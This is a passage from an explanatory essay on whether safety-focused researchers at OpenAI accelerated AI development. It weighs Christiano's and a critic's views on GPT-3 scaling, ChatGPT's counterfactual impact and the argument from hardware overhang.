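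They also disagreed about who else would have done the work. Christiano said that John Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT, would have turned to language models after GPT-3 anyway. Habryka replied that Schulman was also motivated by safety, and might not have done so if people had told him forcefully that the work would speed up commercial AI. Habryka wanted to see a company unconnected to Christiano's circle set up the same kind of training independently. Before ChatGPT, the only other lab he knew of that had set up such training was Anthropic, where many of the same people worked.

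Christiano himself described the general difference in outlook behind this disagreement. He thinks technology mostly follows from fundamentals such as cheaper computing, while Habryka gives more weight to particular decisions and luck. Their numbers are informed guesses, since nobody can check what would have happened in 2022 without ChatGPT. Habryka was also less worried about the lost weeks than about Microsoft and Google joining the race, which he expected to make regulation much harder.

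### Were they accelerationists?

In the same discussion, Christiano also conceded that the main argument for a harmful effect was about safety-minded people helping to train language models at all, not about human feedback.

In 2025 a critic from the safety community made this argument at length, calling Amodei and his colleagues moderate accelerationists. They had scaled up GPT-2 and GPT-3 and publicly explained how. The critic argued that people who wanted more time for safety work would not have published a guide to building stronger models. Four of the scaling-laws paper's ten authors later co-founded Anthropic.

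GPT-3 influenced other developers. Hao reports that in October 2019 Irving brought a memo from OpenAI to DeepMind arguing for larger language models, and that GPT-3 then led DeepMind to put more resources into them. At Google, the head of research wanted to combine the company's computing power to train one giant model. The writer Gwern, whose essay *Scaling hypothesis* discusses GPT-3 at length, thought that what happened in the 2020s would depend on how much people invested in scaling and how fast compute grew.

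The usual defence is that someone else would soon have built these models. The critic answers with Hao's reporting that Google's leaders did not follow their own researcher's advice until ChatGPT frightened them, and that Chinese companies also waited for proof that such models could make money. Hao concludes that only OpenAI, with its wealthy backers and unusual beliefs, would have taken the risk. The critic guesses that OpenAI brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years.

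The growth of language models before GPT-3 suggests that OpenAI reached that size only a few months before someone else would have. Brown and colleagues list the largest transformer language models before GPT-3, which grew from 1.5 billion parameters in early 2019 to 8 billion, 11 billion and finally 17 billion a year later. The last three came from Nvidia, Google and Microsoft. If that growth had continued, someone would have reached the size of GPT-3 by about early 2021. But OpenAI may have saved the industry more time than that, because GPT-2 had helped to start the trend and turning a large model into a product takes more work.

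Others at OpenAI besides Amodei wanted to scale language models. The critic acknowledges that Sutskever officially directed the scaling and that Radford was Amodei's co-lead. OpenAI would probably have kept scaling without the safety researchers, though perhaps more slowly, since Amodei had insisted on one enormous increase in scale when some of his colleagues wanted several smaller ones.

Amodei's plan to get ahead and then delay the release soon failed. OpenAI began offering access to GPT-3 in June 2020, within weeks of publishing the paper. According to Hao, Amodei and others complained to board members that Altman had let them think they had a say in such decisions when he had already made up his mind. Amodei did not have the control over OpenAI's lead that safety researchers would need to gain extra time from it.

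Christiano says another common reason for scaling early at OpenAI was hardware overhang. If developers hold back while chips become cheaper and more plentiful, somebody can later scale up suddenly, and society has less time to react. He would rather AI start transforming society when the largest training runs already cost $10 billion than when they cost $1 billion and could still grow quickly. He also expects most useful safety research to happen on systems that are close to being dangerous, because only those will show the failures that matter. Looking back, he thinks the benefit of scaling early was real and probably larger than the benefit of the extra safety work that slower progress would have allowed.

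The critic objects that demand for chips also increases their supply. Microsoft built more data centres for OpenAI, and Nvidia expanded production, so early scaling did not simply use up hardware that would otherwise have sat unused. This is a good objection, and its strength depends on how much of the later growth in chip production came from the success of large models, which Christiano did not estimate. The critic also points out that anyone in a race can use the same argument, including a company with no interest in safety.
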